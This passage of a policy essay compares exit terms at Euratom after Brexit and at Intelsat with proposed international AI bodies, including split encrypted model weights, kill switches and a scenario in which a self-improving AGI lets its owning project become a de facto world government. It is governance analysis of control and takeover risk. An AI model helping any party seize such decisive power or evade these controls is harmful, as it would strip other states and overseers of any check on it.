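Britain's departure from Euratom was much more orderly. Britain gave notice in March 2017, left in January 2020 and stayed under Euratom's rules until the end of that year. It had about 140 tonnes of civil plutonium on its territory, the largest stock in the world, and Euratom held title to it under its system of public ownership.

The *Agreement on the withdrawal of the United Kingdom* settled title, use and inspection separately:

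- **Title.** The Community gave up ownership of special fissile material in Britain. Title passed to whoever already had the unlimited right to use it, which in many cases was a company and not the British state.
- **Foreign users.** EU states and companies with material in Britain also became its owners. But the Community kept the powers over that material that its old title had given it, including the right to conclude supply contracts and to require storage under supervision.
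- **Inspection.** Britain had to set up its own safeguards system, as effective and as broad in coverage as Euratom's.
- **Equipment.** Britain took over the Community's safeguards equipment on its territory and paid for it at book value.
- **Other promises.** Britain had to honour conditions that foreign suppliers had attached to material and equipment, or agree on something else with those suppliers.

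These terms show that a public body can give up ownership without giving up control, since the Community kept nearly all its powers over EU users' material. Inspection can also continue under a new inspector, as it did when Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation took over the work and the IAEA continued to inspect under a new agreement.

However, Britain's departure from Euratom hardly tests the exit dilemma. Britain had possessed nuclear weapons since 1952, so nobody feared that leaving would give it a bomb, and the other members could let it keep the material. A state that left the Vulnerability Office with a copy of the weights might gain a dangerous capability for the first time.

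The two sides also had to negotiate these terms after Britain gave notice, which worked because both wanted nuclear trade to continue. The founders should settle the exit terms in the original treaty, because a member may leave the Office over a serious quarrel, and that would be a bad time to start negotiating about model weights.

### Satellites over the Atlantic

All three kinds of exit eventually occurred at Intelsat, an international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) tells its history. The United States and its allies founded Intelsat in 1964 under interim agreements that gave the United States 60.1 per cent of the votes, though important decisions also needed votes from other members. The allies accepted American control in return for a promise that everyone would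 renegotiate the agreements. Under the permanent agreements of 1973, the American share could not exceed 40 per cent.

Any member could withdraw on three months' notice. The government of Taiwan did so in 1976, according to United Nations treaty records. Members could also set up a separate system without leaving. Article XIV(d) of the 1973 agreement required them to consult Intelsat first, to ensure that their satellites would not interfere with its own or cause it "significant economic harm". Intelsat's assembly then made a non-binding recommendation. Satellites used solely for national security were exempt.

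At first this freedom was hard to use, because Western members depended on American rockets. It became more valuable after Europe's Ariane rocket first flew in 1979, and a European regional system had its own satellite by 1983. President Reagan allowed American companies to compete with Intelsat in 1984, but his administration wanted to keep them out of the ordinary public telephone network to protect Intelsat's income, according to a policy document reproduced by JAXA, Japan's space agency. From 1988, customers could also send calls through a transatlantic fibre-optic cable.

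Competition in rich countries forced Intelsat to cut its prices. Because its rules banned price discrimination, which amounted to an access duty, poor countries with no alternative got the lower prices too. Hirschman's worry about the customers left behind was therefore less serious at Intelsat than on the Nigerian railway. But rich members then had less reason to support the organisation, and in 2001 the members privatised it.

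A small intergovernmental body, ITSO, remained to protect the orbital positions that the members had shared. ITSO's *Report of the DG on the Amended Article XII(c)(ii)* (2026) says that several have been lost in recent years. In the latest case, the government responsible asked to cancel the registration four days before a stronger protective rule took effect. If the Office's founders pass its weights to private firms, they should bring the new owners' duties into force before the transfer.

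Intelsat's monopoly could end gradually because a rival satellite threatened its income, not anyone's life. Its history is good evidence that members' ability to leave restrains a commercial monopoly, but it is little help in judging whether to let members build their own version of a dangerous capability.

### An Intelsat for AI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a project to build artificial general intelligence, based on Intelsat. The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes, and major decisions would need a two-thirds majority and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. Nobody in a member country could train a model with more than 10^27 operations without the project's permission. This restriction is far broader than the Vulnerability Office's mandate, since it covers all of the largest models.

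The nine founding members would each hold part of the encrypted weights, and any six could unlock them. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches. Forethought includes these measures in case the United States tries to seize the project after it succeeds.

The draft treaty has no withdrawal clause. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which Finke quotes, a treaty that doesn't mention withdrawal generally doesn't allow it, unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. Members would instead renegotiate the treaty within five years of the development of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. A country that left anyway and trained a very large model without permission would lose all AI-related trade, which would be a heavy penalty for most countries.

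### When the lead outgrows the notice period

*Thoughts on AGI and world government* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2026) describes how a right to leave could become worthless. If the first AGI quickly improves itself until it is far more capable than people, the project that owns it might automate the economy, raise an army and stop everyone else from building a rival. It could become a world government in practice. The project might give power back, but "that would be the project's choice".

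By a rough calculation, a notice period would help little. Forethought's proposal includes a scenario in which algorithms become 100,000 times more efficient in a single year. If the gains came at a steady rate and a departing member received none of them, it would need about 46 times as much computing power as the project to get the same result after Finke's four months, and 100,000 times as much after a year.

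Nobody knows whether AI will improve that fast. MacAskill and Hadshar say it depends on the speed, scale and concentration of progress, and that other countries might keep the balance by threatening war or withholding parts needed to make chips. Kill switches and split keys could also help, but only if members used them before the project had a decisive lead. Renegotiation might also come too late, because members of an AGI project could find their bargaining position much worse by the time talks began. Intelsat's allies, by contrast, expected theirs to improve as they caught up.

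The objection is strongest against a monopoly on automated AI research, because the holder's lead would cover almost everything AI can do. It is weaker against the Vulnerability Office, whose members would keep their own AI companies and could build a replacement from general models that are nearly as good at finding flaws. The Office could still try to stop a member from leaving by breaking into that member's laboratories. Reviewers should therefore examine every search of a departing member's systems from the day it gives notice until it has a working replacement.
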